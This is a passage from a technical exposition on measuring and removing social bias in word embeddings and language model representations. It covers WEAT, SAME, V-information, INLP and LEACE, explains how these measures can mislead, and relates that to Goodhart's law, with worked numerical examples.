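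| Word scores in X | Word scores in Y | Gap | Standard deviation | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, −0.3 | 0.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.001, 0.001 | −0.001, −0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 2 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

If half the words in each list score 0.3 and the other half score −0.3, every word is biased but the effect size is zero. This can happen when the words carry one stereotype but the researcher has sorted them into X and Y by another. If every word in X scores 0.001 and every word in Y scores −0.001, the effect size is at its maximum, although the associations are negligible.

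If all four words score 0.3, they all lean male, but the effect size is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. The same happens if all four score exactly 0, so even a perfectly unbiased set has no effect size. Schröder and colleagues call a set *skewed* if its words lean towards one group on average. They prove that the effect size can miss skew by using a set with identical scores and counting zero divided by zero as zero. The scores of 0.2 and 0.4 in the last row prove the same point without dividing zero by zero.

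This makes the effect size, d, a poor measure of debiasing. Cutting every word score by 99% would shrink the gap and the standard deviation equally and leave d unchanged, while merely adding random noise to the scores within each list would lower it.

Some software avoids the problem by leaving out the division. *DEBIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021), a platform for measuring and reducing bias in embeddings, reports the difference between the summed word scores of X and Y as the effect size. This number falls when the associations weaken, but opposite leanings within a list still cancel, and it grows with the number of words. Two papers that report a WEAT "effect size" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

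### Adding more stereotyped words

Schröder and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with vectors from the language model BERT. With "footballer" and "bishop" as X, and "hairdresser" and "sociologist" as Y, the effect size was 1.73. They report that it fell to about 0.00002 when they replaced "bishop" with "lawmaker" and "sociologist" with "nurse", which had more extreme word scores, and to −0.09 when they replaced only "sociologist" with "nurse".

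These figures can't all be right. If "nurse" leans further towards the female list than "sociologist" does, it lowers the average of Y and widens the gap, so a positive effect size must stay positive. When each list has two words and both words in X score above both words in Y, the effect size can't be lower than 1.15.

The effect size can fall somewhat even when the gap between the two lists' average scores grows. If one list has scores of 0.1 and 0.1 and the other has −0.1 and −0.1, the effect size is 2. Changing one score in the first list to 0.5 and one in the second to −0.5 triples the gap, but it also increases the spread, so the effect size falls to 1.66. In their 2024 paper, Schröder and colleagues found a real case in DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, where one selection of job titles separated stereotypically male and female jobs more clearly than another but had the lower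 effect size.

### Bias reported where the text has none

WEAT can also give a nonzero score to a word that is unbiased in the training text. In the idealised embedding that Ethayarajh and colleagues analyse, such a word has the same dot product with both attribute words in a pair. Its cosines with them can still differ because more frequent words have longer vectors, so its score is zero only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

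For example, suppose a target word of length 1 has a dot product of 0.6 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, so the word score is 0.1. A second target word, also of length 1, with dot products of 0.3 would score 0.05. Neither word is biased in the text, but comparing them gives an effect size of 2. Pairs such as "man" and "woman" have roughly equal frequencies in most text, so the problem often goes unnoticed in tests of gender. Lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not have similar frequencies.

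Schröder and colleagues defend cosine because some programs, such as those that cluster documents, use it directly. For those programs, vector length doesn't matter, and a difference in cosine is a real difference in treatment. The disagreement is about whether "unbiased" describes the training text or the finished vectors, and a proof about one doesn't apply to the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that if every list contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the two word scores are exactly equal. They conclude that a researcher can make virtually any word look biased relative to another by choosing the attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "woman" and "man", with an effect size of 2 in both cases. For "dog" and "cat", one choice of attributes gave the maximum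 effect size even though the two scores differed by only 0.001.

They describe these results as highly significant, with p-values of 0. But two target words can be divided in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5, and it is 0 whenever the result goes in the predicted direction. If the test also counted divisions whose difference equals the real one, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' verbal description implies, the p-value could never be below 0.5. The examples are good evidence that the choice of attribute words can reverse a result, but they don't show how easily someone could do this with the standard lists, which have at least eight words in the tests of gender.

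### Interpreting a low score

May and colleagues extended WEAT to systems that represent whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into plain templates such as "This is …" and compares the sentence vectors. They warn that such tests can show the presence of bias but not its absence. Their results for flowers and insects support this warning well, because nobody disputes that association and developers had no reason to remove it.

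May and colleagues tested associations for flowers and insects using single words as input. Averaged GloVe vectors gave an effect size of 1.50, while three newer models, ELMo, GPT and BERT, gave −0.03, 0.20 and 0.22, none of them statistically significant. With sentences as input, the same three models gave 0.42, 0.81 and 0.62, all significant, so the single-word test had missed an association that was there. BERT's effect sizes for European and African American names were also close to zero, at −0.11 with words and 0.05 with sentences. Because the test had already missed one association, these scores are weak evidence that BERT treats the names alike.

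ELMo's results suggest a reason for such failures. Three of the tests compare the same two groups of names using lists of different sizes, and an association should be easier to detect with larger lists. ELMo's sentence vectors showed the opposite, with p-values of 1 and 0.97 for the tests with larger lists and 0.0001 for the test with the smallest. May and colleagues infer that ELMo represents similar words quite differently from one another, so a list doesn't stand for one coherent concept. They also suspect that cosine is a poor measure of similarity for these models.

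*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) presents a program that generates association tests automatically, and argues that finding no biases in an embedding is evidence that it has none. An automatic search can find associations that a researcher would not think to test, such as those between Indian surnames and caste. The strength of this evidence depends on the search's chance of detecting a bias that exists, and the flower test shows that this chance can be low for some models.

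Researchers now also give language models word-association tests to answer in words. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models show less bias on such a test when they reason before answering. This reasoning doesn't change what a model learned in training, so the lower score can't mean that the model has lost the associations.

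### Direct Bias, MAC and SAME

Two other cosine scores do not divide the target words into X and Y. *Direct Bias*, from Bolukbasi and colleagues, is the average of |cos(w, g)|^c over a list of neutral words, where g is their gender direction. The exponent c sets how strict the score is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to the size of its cosine with g, and with c = 0, any word with a component along g counts as fully biased. The absolute value keeps positive and negative cosines from cancelling. The score lies between 0 and 1, and Schröder and colleagues prove it is magnitude-comparable.

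Direct Bias is unreliable because its direction g comes from a principal component, which follows the largest variation among the word pairs and not necessarily the difference between the groups. Suppose "he" is at (1, −2), "she" at (−1, 2), "man" at (1, 2) and "woman" at (−1, −2). On average, the male and female words differ only in the first coordinate, but the words in each pair differ more in the second, so g is (0, 1). A neutral word at (0, 1) has the same average cosine with both groups, but its Direct Bias is 1, the maximum. A word at (1, 0) is closer to both male words than to either female word, but its Direct Bias is 0.

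Something similar happened with real vectors when Schröder and colleagues computed g from 25 word pairs in BERT. The result mostly reflected two unusual pairs, and without them g represented the other 23 much better.

*Mean average cosine similarity*, or MAC, is meant for attributes with more than two groups. It averages the distance 1 − cos(w, a) over every target word w and attribute word a, and a value of 1 means no bias. It never compares one group with another, and it meets neither requirement. If "he" and "she" point in opposite directions and "secretary" has cosines of 0.8 with "she" and −0.8 with "he", the two distances are 0.2 and 1.8. Their average is 1, which counts as no bias. If "he" and "she" had different vectors, a word could have a cosine of 0.5 with both, and it would score 0.5 and count as biased.

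To meet both requirements, Schröder and colleagues propose SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings). For two groups, SAME divides WEAT's word score by ‖â − b̂‖, which gives cos(w, â − b̂), and averages the absolute values over all target words. This two-group score is Direct Bias with c = 1 and a better-chosen direction. For more groups, SAME takes the difference between one reference group's average and each other group's average, and measures how much of a word's vector lies in the space these differences span.

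The researchers prove that SAME is both trustworthy and comparable, provided that the groups' averages differ and the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are groups. For two groups, the proof is that a word's cosine with â − b̂ is zero exactly when its average similarities to the two lists are equal, and that an average of absolute values is zero only if every value is zero. If ‖â − b̂‖ is 1, the SAME scores for the four sets of word scores in the table are 0.3, 0.001, 0.3 and 0.3.

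The paper also offers two companion scores, one for skew (the mean of the signed word scores) and one for stereotype (their spread). A zero on either one alone does not mean there is no bias, because word scores of 0.3 and −0.3 have zero skew, and identical word scores of 0.3 have zero spread. A summary table in the paper nevertheless lists both as trustworthy, which contradicts the paper's theorems.

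A SAME score of zero can hide biases that cancel among the attribute words, because the definition uses each list's average. If "nurse" has cosines of 0.5 with "she", 0.3 with "he", 0.2 with "woman" and 0.4 with "man", its average is 0.35 for both groups and its score is zero, even though it is closer to "she" than to "he" and closer to "man" than to "woman". SAME also doesn't measure how close the target words are to each other. Removing each target word's projection on â − b̂ brings the score to exactly zero, but clusters like those Gonen and Goldberg found can remain.

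Schröder and colleagues also tested the scores on models whose bias they had set. They trained 330 copies of BERT on sentences that paired 258 occupations with male or female pronouns in chosen proportions. To check that the models had learned those proportions, they had the models fill in missing pronouns in new sentences.

For single words, the researchers measured how well each score tracked the proportions in the training sentences, using R², which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none. SAME and WEAT's word score, which differ only by a constant factor within any one model, had an average R² of about 0.4. Direct Bias averaged about 0.1 and MAC about 0. For whole sets of occupations, SAME tracked the total amount of bias more closely than WEAT's effect size did. SAME also changed much less when the researchers used a random half of the occupations, by an average of 0.16% of its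 range, compared with 4% for WEAT.

The results for single words varied widely between models. The researchers suggest that some models may store the bias nonlinearly, which would affect their choice of pronouns but not the cosines. They conclude that no cosine score, including their own, fully captures the biases in these models. A model could therefore have a SAME score of zero, with every occupation equally close on average to the male and female words, and still fill in "he" for one occupation and "she" for another.

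## Bias as what a linear classifier can predict

Unlike association scores, a definition based on prediction doesn't depend on word lists that a researcher chooses. Under this definition, a representation is unbiased if a probe trained to predict the protected attribute does no better than it would by ignoring the representation. Gonen and Goldberg used probes in this way to show what remained after projection, but turning the test into a definition requires deciding which probes to allow and what counts as doing better. Researchers have made these decisions differently, so the same vectors can be biased under one definition and unbiased under another.

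### Information that a limited predictor can use

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing. The paper proposes *V-information*, which counts only the information that predictors from a specified family V can use.

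Each predictor in V takes a vector x and gives every group a probability. Its loss on a person is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that person's true group. The loss is 0 for a prediction that is certain and right, 1 for a probability of one half, and very large for a confident mistake. Write H_V(Z | X) for the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees the vectors, and H_V(Z) for the lowest it can reach without them. Then

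I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

V must allow a predictor to ignore its input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

In the earlier example, 85 of the 100 surgeons and 9 of the 100 nurses are men. Without the vectors, the best prediction gives each person a 0.47 probability of being a man, and the average loss is 0.997 bits. If the vectors contain only occupation, a logistic classifier (a linear classifier that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function) can use them to predict 0.85 for surgeons and 0.09 for nurses, which lowers the average loss to 0.523 bits. The vectors therefore hold 0.47 bits of usable information about gender.

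Processing a vector cannot increase its mutual information with the protected attribute Z, but it can increase its V-information about Z, as decrypting a message does. So even if a family of probes cannot predict Z from a representation, the same family may be able to predict it after further processing.

The choice of classifier family also matters in practice. Some methods learn fair representations by training against an adversary that tries to predict the protected attribute. Xu and colleagues tested such representations on three standard fairness datasets, using several families of neural networks as attackers. The representations usually leaked the least information about the attribute to the family used as the adversary in training.

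### Guardedness and iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, call a representation ε-guarded against a family V of predictors if its V-information about Z is less than ε. If the V-information is zero, no predictor in the family has a lower average loss than the best constant guess.

*Null It Out* had earlier defined a representation as linearly guarded if no linear classifier predicts Z more accurately than always guessing the largest group. The paper's method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict Z and removes each vector's projection on the classifier's weights, which leaves that classifier unable to distinguish the groups. Other directions may still predict Z, so INLP repeats the process with a new classifier trained on the edited vectors, until new classifiers can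 no longer predict Z.

On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds, using directions learned from data, cut it to 54.4%, while removing the differences between the words in ten hand-picked pairs cut it only to 80.7%. The associations in three tests with first names were also no longer significant. But the correlation between a profession's original projection and its share of gendered neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, so vectors that were almost unbiased by the linear definition were still biased by Gonen and Goldberg's.

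Each round of INLP for a two-group attribute can remove a dimension, and many of these removals are unnecessary. The single mean-difference projection from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* protects about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP, and it changes fewer of the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words.

### Why equal means are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explain in *LEACE* why one direction can suffice. Under their definition, a representation linearly guards Z if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never greater than the average of their two losses. Squared error and the logistic classifier's loss are both convex.

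They prove that three conditions are equivalent:

- The representation linearly guards Z.
- Every group has the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate has zero covariance with membership of every group.

The proof that equal means imply guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two points to any average:

1. Take a linear predictor b + Ax and one group. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor's average loss over the group is at least the loss at its average prediction for the group.
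2. Because the predictor is linear, its average prediction for the group is b + A times the group's mean vector.
3. All groups have the same mean, μ, so the average prediction is b + Aμ for every group.
4. Since b + Aμ is a constant, some constant prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor.

For the converse, consider two groups and the logistic loss, and let p be the share of people in group 1. If no linear prediction beats the best constant prediction, p, then the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at that prediction, which gives p E[X] = p E[X | Z = 1]. The mean of group 1 therefore equals the overall mean, and so does the mean of group 2. The paper proves this for any number of groups. Since zero V-information for logistic classifiers makes the group means equal, it also guarantees protection under every other convex loss.

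The third condition follows from the formula for the covariance between coordinate i and membership of group j:

Cov(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) = P(Z = j) × (E[Xᵢ | Z = j] − E[Xᵢ])

This is zero exactly when the group's mean in that coordinate equals the overall mean.

### The smallest edit that equalises the means

Many edits make the group means equal, including one that replaces every vector with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the edit that changes the vectors least on average. It considers edits of the form Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b a constant vector. Such an edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when MΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the table of covariances between coordinates and groups. The edit with the smallest mean squared change is

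r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula works in three steps:

1. *Whiten.* Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the vectors' covariance matrix. The coordinates are now uncorrelated and have variance 1. (If the vectors don't vary in some direction, W leaves that direction out.)
2. *Project.* Apply P, which keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies in directions correlated with Z. These directions are the ones that the columns of WΣ_XZ span.
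3. *Unwhiten.* Use W⁺, which reverses the whitening, to turn that part back into the original coordinates, and subtract it from x.

The same edit is also the smallest under other ways of measuring squared distance, including those that weight some coordinates more heavily.

With two groups, the formula simplifies. Let d be the difference between the group means and let w = Σ⁻¹d, where Σ is the vectors' covariance matrix, assumed invertible. Then

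r(x) = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · d)] d

LEACE therefore uses w to set how much to subtract and d to set the direction. INLP uses its classifier's weight vector for both, and the mean-difference method uses d for both.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with four equally likely points in two groups, here called + and −. The table adds the first round of INLP, whose classifier has weights proportional to (−1, 1).

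| Original point | Group | INLP, one round | Mean-difference projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | + | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | − | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | + | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | − | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Means of + and − | | (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) | both (0, 0) | both (0, 0) |
| Mean squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

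After one round of INLP the group means still differ, and a new linear classifier would classify three of the four points correctly. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension and leave four identical points. The other two methods finish in one step. LEACE changes the points less because it keeps the part of the second coordinate that can be predicted from the first, which carries no information about the group.

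This advantage disappears for users who retrain an unregularised linear model on the edited vectors. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that LEACE and a related method called SPLINCE give identical predictions after this retraining, because both remove the same direction when there are two groups. The same reasoning applies to the mean-difference method. In the table, a classifier with weights (2, 0) on the mean-difference output gives the same scores as one with weights (1, 1) on LEACE's output.

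A smaller edit does help when an already trained model must use the edited vectors. Belrose and colleagues erased linear information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection method that guarantees the same guardedness. The loss stayed at 0.69 when they removed random directions instead.

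### Gender in BERT's vectors

The main bias experiment in *LEACE* uses a dataset of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The researchers represented each biography by a vector from BERT's last layer and erased gender from it. Removing one direction brought logistic probes for gender down to chance. Neither INLP nor RLACE, the method from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, quite achieved this after removing up to 100 directions, although RLACE came close.

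They also trained a classifier to predict professions, measured the gap between its true positive rates for men and women in each profession, and combined these gaps as a root mean square.

| | Accuracy on professions | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, with the profession classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

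The paper emphasises the second row, where the gap falls by 58%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women also falls, from 0.867 to 0.392. These results apparently come from a profession classifier trained before the erasure, since refitting the classifier on the edited vectors changes the results. The third row applies to anyone who trains a new model on the edited vectors, and there the gap falls by only a fifth.

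The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers men and women across the whole dataset, while the gap compares those in the same profession. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) likewise reports that most erasure methods it tested on the biographies met the linear constraint but left gender easy to recover within a profession. *Null It Out* had reduced the gap for a refitted classifier further, from 0.184 to 0.095, by training each of its 300 gender classifiers within a single profession, but accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

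The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the edit. He et al. note that a logistic probe fitted to those same data must do no better than chance, so an auditor who finds this result learns nothing about new people. The group means in a sample differ somewhat from those in the population, so a difference between the group means remains in new data after the edit. In whitened coordinates, the squared length of this difference grows in proportion to d/n, the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. For vectors of 768 numbers, d/n is 0.003 with the 255,710 training biographies in *Null It Out*, but would be 0.77 with 1,000.

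### How four classes can reveal the group

*Null It Out* claimed that a linear layer retrained on guarded vectors "cannot take Z into account" and would therefore classify people fairly. Ravfogel and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that paper, later found an error in this argument. The layer's scores are linear functions of the vector, but a classifier with several classes then picks the class with the largest score, and that step is not linear.

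Suppose four equally likely points lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A point belongs to group A if the product of its coordinates is positive and to group B if it is negative. Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the points are linearly guarded, and LEACE would leave them unchanged. Suppose also that a linear model has four classes, with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1).

| Point | Group | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Predicted class |
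|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | B | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 4 |

Classes 1 and 3 contain only group A, and classes 2 and 4 only group B, so anyone who sees the predicted class knows the group. For logistic classifiers, the vectors have zero V-information about the group, while the predicted classes have 1 bit, the most possible for two equally common groups. The vectors already had 1 bit of mutual information with the group, and picking the largest score made that information usable by a logistic classifier.

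Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example. Suppose flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions that each contain members of only one group. They prove that even if the vectors are guarded against log-linear models (logistic classifiers and their multiclass versions), there is a multiclass log-linear model whose predicted classes have V-information as close to 1 bit as desired. The proof gives each region its own class. The weights for that class are a sum of vectors perpendicular to the boundaries, each with a plus or minus sign depending on which side of the boundary the region lies. Each point then scores highest for its own region's class, and multiplying all the weights by a large number pushes the probability of that class towards 1.

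To see whether this happens with real vectors, the researchers used RLACE to erase gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies. They then stacked two log-linear models. The first put each biography into one of K classes, and the second predicted gender from the class alone. They trained the two together to predict gender, with K ranging from 2 to 64. Four to eight classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender.

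These classes did not correspond to professions, because they were chosen during training to reveal gender. The researchers caution that ordinary classifiers don't necessarily leak as much. Still, a useful profession classifier is likely to leak some information about gender, because profession is itself a clue to gender, as with the surgeons and nurses. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge the multiclass leak in a footnote and point out that the stacked model is not linear.

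### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

Linear guardedness can also fail to equalise decisions between groups when there are only two outcomes. Suppose each person has a single score. In group A, 90% of people score 1 and 10% score −9. In group B, 10% score 9 and 90% score −1. Both groups have a mean of 0, so the scores are linearly guarded. A program that accepts everyone with a score above 0 accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

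A randomly chosen member of A also outscores a randomly chosen member of B 81% of the time. If the groups are equally common, guessing "A" for positive scores and "B" for negative ones is right 90% of the time.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which covers only convex losses. The number of mistakes is not a convex loss, and it counts confident and narrow errors equally. A logistic classifier with a weight of 0.1 on the score would make the same guesses, but its average loss is 1.016 bits, slightly worse than the 1 bit of a constant guess. Its loss is large for the few people with scores of −9 and 9, because its guesses about them are confident and wrong. The best logistic classifier therefore gives the score no weight.

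*LEACE* also shows that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for every linear classifier. The paper uses this term to mean that the average of f(X) is the same in every group, where f(X) is the linear score before any threshold, although the term often refers to demographic parity. In the example, the average score is 0 in both groups, so the paper's condition holds even though the acceptance rates differ by 80 percentage points. The difference grows as the rare scores become rarer and more extreme. It reaches 98 points when 99% of A has a score of 1 and 1% has a score of −99, with the signs reversed for B.

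If the groups' scores had the same distribution apart from their means, equalising the means would equalise acceptance at every threshold. After LEACE, acceptance rates can therefore differ only as far as the scores are spread differently within each group. Linear guardedness does not limit these differences in spread, but erasure methods that also target nonlinear information are designed to reduce them.

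### A guarantee for decisions with two outcomes

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the vectors are ε-guarded and there are two groups, then the two-outcome decisions of any linear classifier also have V-information below ε about the group. The scores above are linearly guarded, yet the decisions reveal the group 90% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes guardedness against a different family of predictors.

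Predictors in this family first compute a linear score, as a logistic classifier does. They then output only two probabilities, δ for the group that the score favours and 1 − δ for the other, however strong the score is. This removes the extra penalty for confident mistakes that protected the scores in the example. If δ is more than one half, the V-information for the family works out as

(best accuracy of a linear classifier − share of the largest group) × log₂[δ / (1 − δ)]

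Guardedness against this family therefore limits accuracy. In the example, the best accuracy is 0.9 and each group's share is 0.5, so with δ = 0.75 the V-information is 0.63 bits instead of zero. The theorem's assumption fails, so its conclusion need not hold. The four points in the previous example also fail the assumption, because a linear boundary that separates (1, 1) from the other three points puts three of the four in the correct group.

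The proof works because a linear decision splits the space at a single flat boundary. A predictor in the family that sees only the decision can guess A on one side and B on the other, the reverse, or the same group everywhere. A predictor in the family that sees the vectors can use any of these rules too, so the decision can't give the family any information it couldn't already get from the vectors.

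Ravfogel and colleagues also define guardedness directly by accuracy. They motivate this with a classifier that always gives the true group a probability just above one half, so it is never wrong but its loss is close to that of guessing. Multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would bring its loss close to zero, so the vectors in this example aren't guarded. The scores with equal means are an example of guarded vectors that still allow high accuracy.

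The accuracy definition limits how much a linear classifier's decisions can differ between groups. If the two groups are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the group with accuracy above 1/2 + ε, then any linear classifier's acceptance rates for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. (The paper's bound is 4ε because it adds the gap in acceptance rates to the equal gap in rejection rates.) In the example, ε is 0.4 and the acceptance rates differ by 0.8, which is exactly 2ε.

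The researchers tested two-way decisions between pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. RLACE defends against ordinary log-linear models, so they applied the two-probability rule only after training. Log-linear probes for gender were at most 2% more accurate than always guessing the larger group. If the groups were equal in size, that would limit the difference in acceptance rates to about 4 percentage points. Classifiers trained to tell the two professions apart leaked much less information about gender than the original vectors contained. Two-outcome classifiers trained to leak gender leaked more, but still less than the original vectors contained.

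The condition that the groups be equally common is essential. Suppose that, among 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, everyone in B and 10 people in A score 1, and the rest score 0. Guessing "B" for a score of 1 and "A" for a score of 0 is right for 90 people, and so is guessing "A" for everyone. No linear classifier does better, so the scores are guarded under the accuracy definition and against the two-probability family. Yet a program that accepts people with a score of 1 accepts all of group B and 11% of group A. The scores are not linearly guarded in LEACE's sense, because the group means differ (0.11 for A and 1 for B).

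## Why optimising against a measure weakens it as evidence

An embedding can score zero on a bias measure because its training text contained few stereotypes, or because a program edited it until the score was zero. Training text with few stereotypes would leave many other features of the embedding unbiased too, whereas an edit may have changed only what the measure uses.

### How an edit breaks the link between score and bias

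Suppose stereotyped text moves the vector for "nurse" along the gender direction and also closer to words about caring, appearance and family. These four effects all grow as the text becomes more stereotyped. Three embeddings trained on mildly, moderately and strongly stereotyped text might have values of 1, 2 and 3 for every effect, which gives total biases of 4, 8 and 12. A measure that uses only the gender direction would work perfectly here, because the total is always four times the score. Removing only the first effect from each embedding would make all three score 0 but leave total biases of 3, 6 and 9.

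Debiasing methods tend to produce this result because their designers want to keep everything else useful in the embedding. In its simplest form, the method solves a constrained minimisation:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² subject to m(x′) = 0

Here x is the original vector, x′ the edited one and m the measure. If m is the projection on a direction g of length 1, the smallest edit that makes m zero is x′ = x − (g·x)g, which is Bolukbasi and colleagues' neutralise step before rescaling. The change x′ − x has a part along g and a part at right angles to it. The part along g must be −(g·x)g to make the projection zero. Any part at right angles would make the change larger without affecting the measure, so the smallest edit leaves everything at right angles to g as it was.

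In a 300-dimensional embedding, the vectors with zero projection onto the gender direction form a 299-dimensional space. Some embeddings in that space have no gender bias, while others put all the stereotypically female occupations in one cluster. The minimisation selects the one closest to the biased original, which is how the clusters that Gonen and Goldberg found could survive.

How strongly a zero score suggests that an embedding is unbiased depends on how often biased embeddings also score zero. Suppose that, among unedited embeddings, 90% of the unbiased ones and 5% of the biased ones score about zero. An unbiased embedding is then 18 times as likely as a biased one to get that score, so an auditor who was 50% confident that an embedding was unbiased should be about 95% confident after seeing a zero. If the embedding was edited by a method that always produces a zero, the auditor should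 stay at 50%, because the embedding would score zero whether or not it was still biased.

The edit may still have reduced bias, but the evidence for that comes from a test the edit had not targeted. Removing the gender direction roughly halved the gap between stereotyped and reversed sentences in Zhao and colleagues' pronoun test.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can occur in debiasing.

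- *Causal.* Someone intervenes in a way that changes the relationship between proxy and goal. In the variant they call metric manipulation, the intervention sets the proxy and affects nothing else, as when a teacher changes students' grades. Projecting out a gender direction is close to this.
- *Extremal.* Optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. In an unedited embedding, the projections of thousands of occupation words are never all exactly zero, so correlations observed in unedited embeddings are a poor guide to one where they are.
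- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the best score also selects for lucky noise. This affects anyone who tries many debiasing methods and reports the one with the lowest score.
- *Adversarial.* Another party with different goals exploits the proxy. A company might tune a product to pass an audit whose tests it knows.

Optimising a proxy can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by extreme amounts. The theorem is about pushing a measure ever higher, so it doesn't directly apply to a score whose target is zero, but both outcomes occur in debiasing. *No Free Lunch in Language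 Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four methods to ten language models and found that reducing one targeted bias could make others worse.

### Elazar and Goldberg's experiment

The clearest demonstration comes from training a model directly against a probe. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on tweets, either to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative, with labels taken from its emojis, or to detect whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attribute was the tweet author's race, gender or age, with two groups for each. A program assigned the race labels from the author's location and choice of words, so they largely reflect dialect. The researchers balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time for both the task and the attribute.

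The system has three parts. An *encoder* (a recurrent network, which reads the words in order) turns each tweet into a vector of 300 numbers. A task classifier predicts the task label from the vector, and an *adversary* predicts the protected attribute from it. Both classifiers are small neural networks with one hidden layer. The adversary's training minimises its own loss, while the encoder and task classifier minimise

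task loss − λ × adversary's loss

so the encoder improves when the adversary gets worse. A *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary makes it possible to train everything at once. When the network computes its predictions, this layer passes the vector on unchanged. When training works backwards through the network to adjust its weights, the layer multiplies the adjustment signal by −λ. The signal that improves the adversary therefore changes the encoder in the opposite direction.

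This worked as measured by the adversary's accuracy, which fell to about 50% in the test with sentiment and race and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new probe on its vectors. The probe had the same architecture, training tweets and test tweets as the adversary, but it reached 56.0%. Sampling error with 10,000 test tweets is about half a percentage point, which is too small to explain the difference.

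| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, encoder trained without adversary | Fresh probe, encoder trained with adversary | Share of leakage removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

The last column compares how far the two accuracies are from 50%. Adversarial training removed some information, but in three of the four settings it removed less than half of what the fresh probe could find. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in all four, which would suggest that almost nothing was left.

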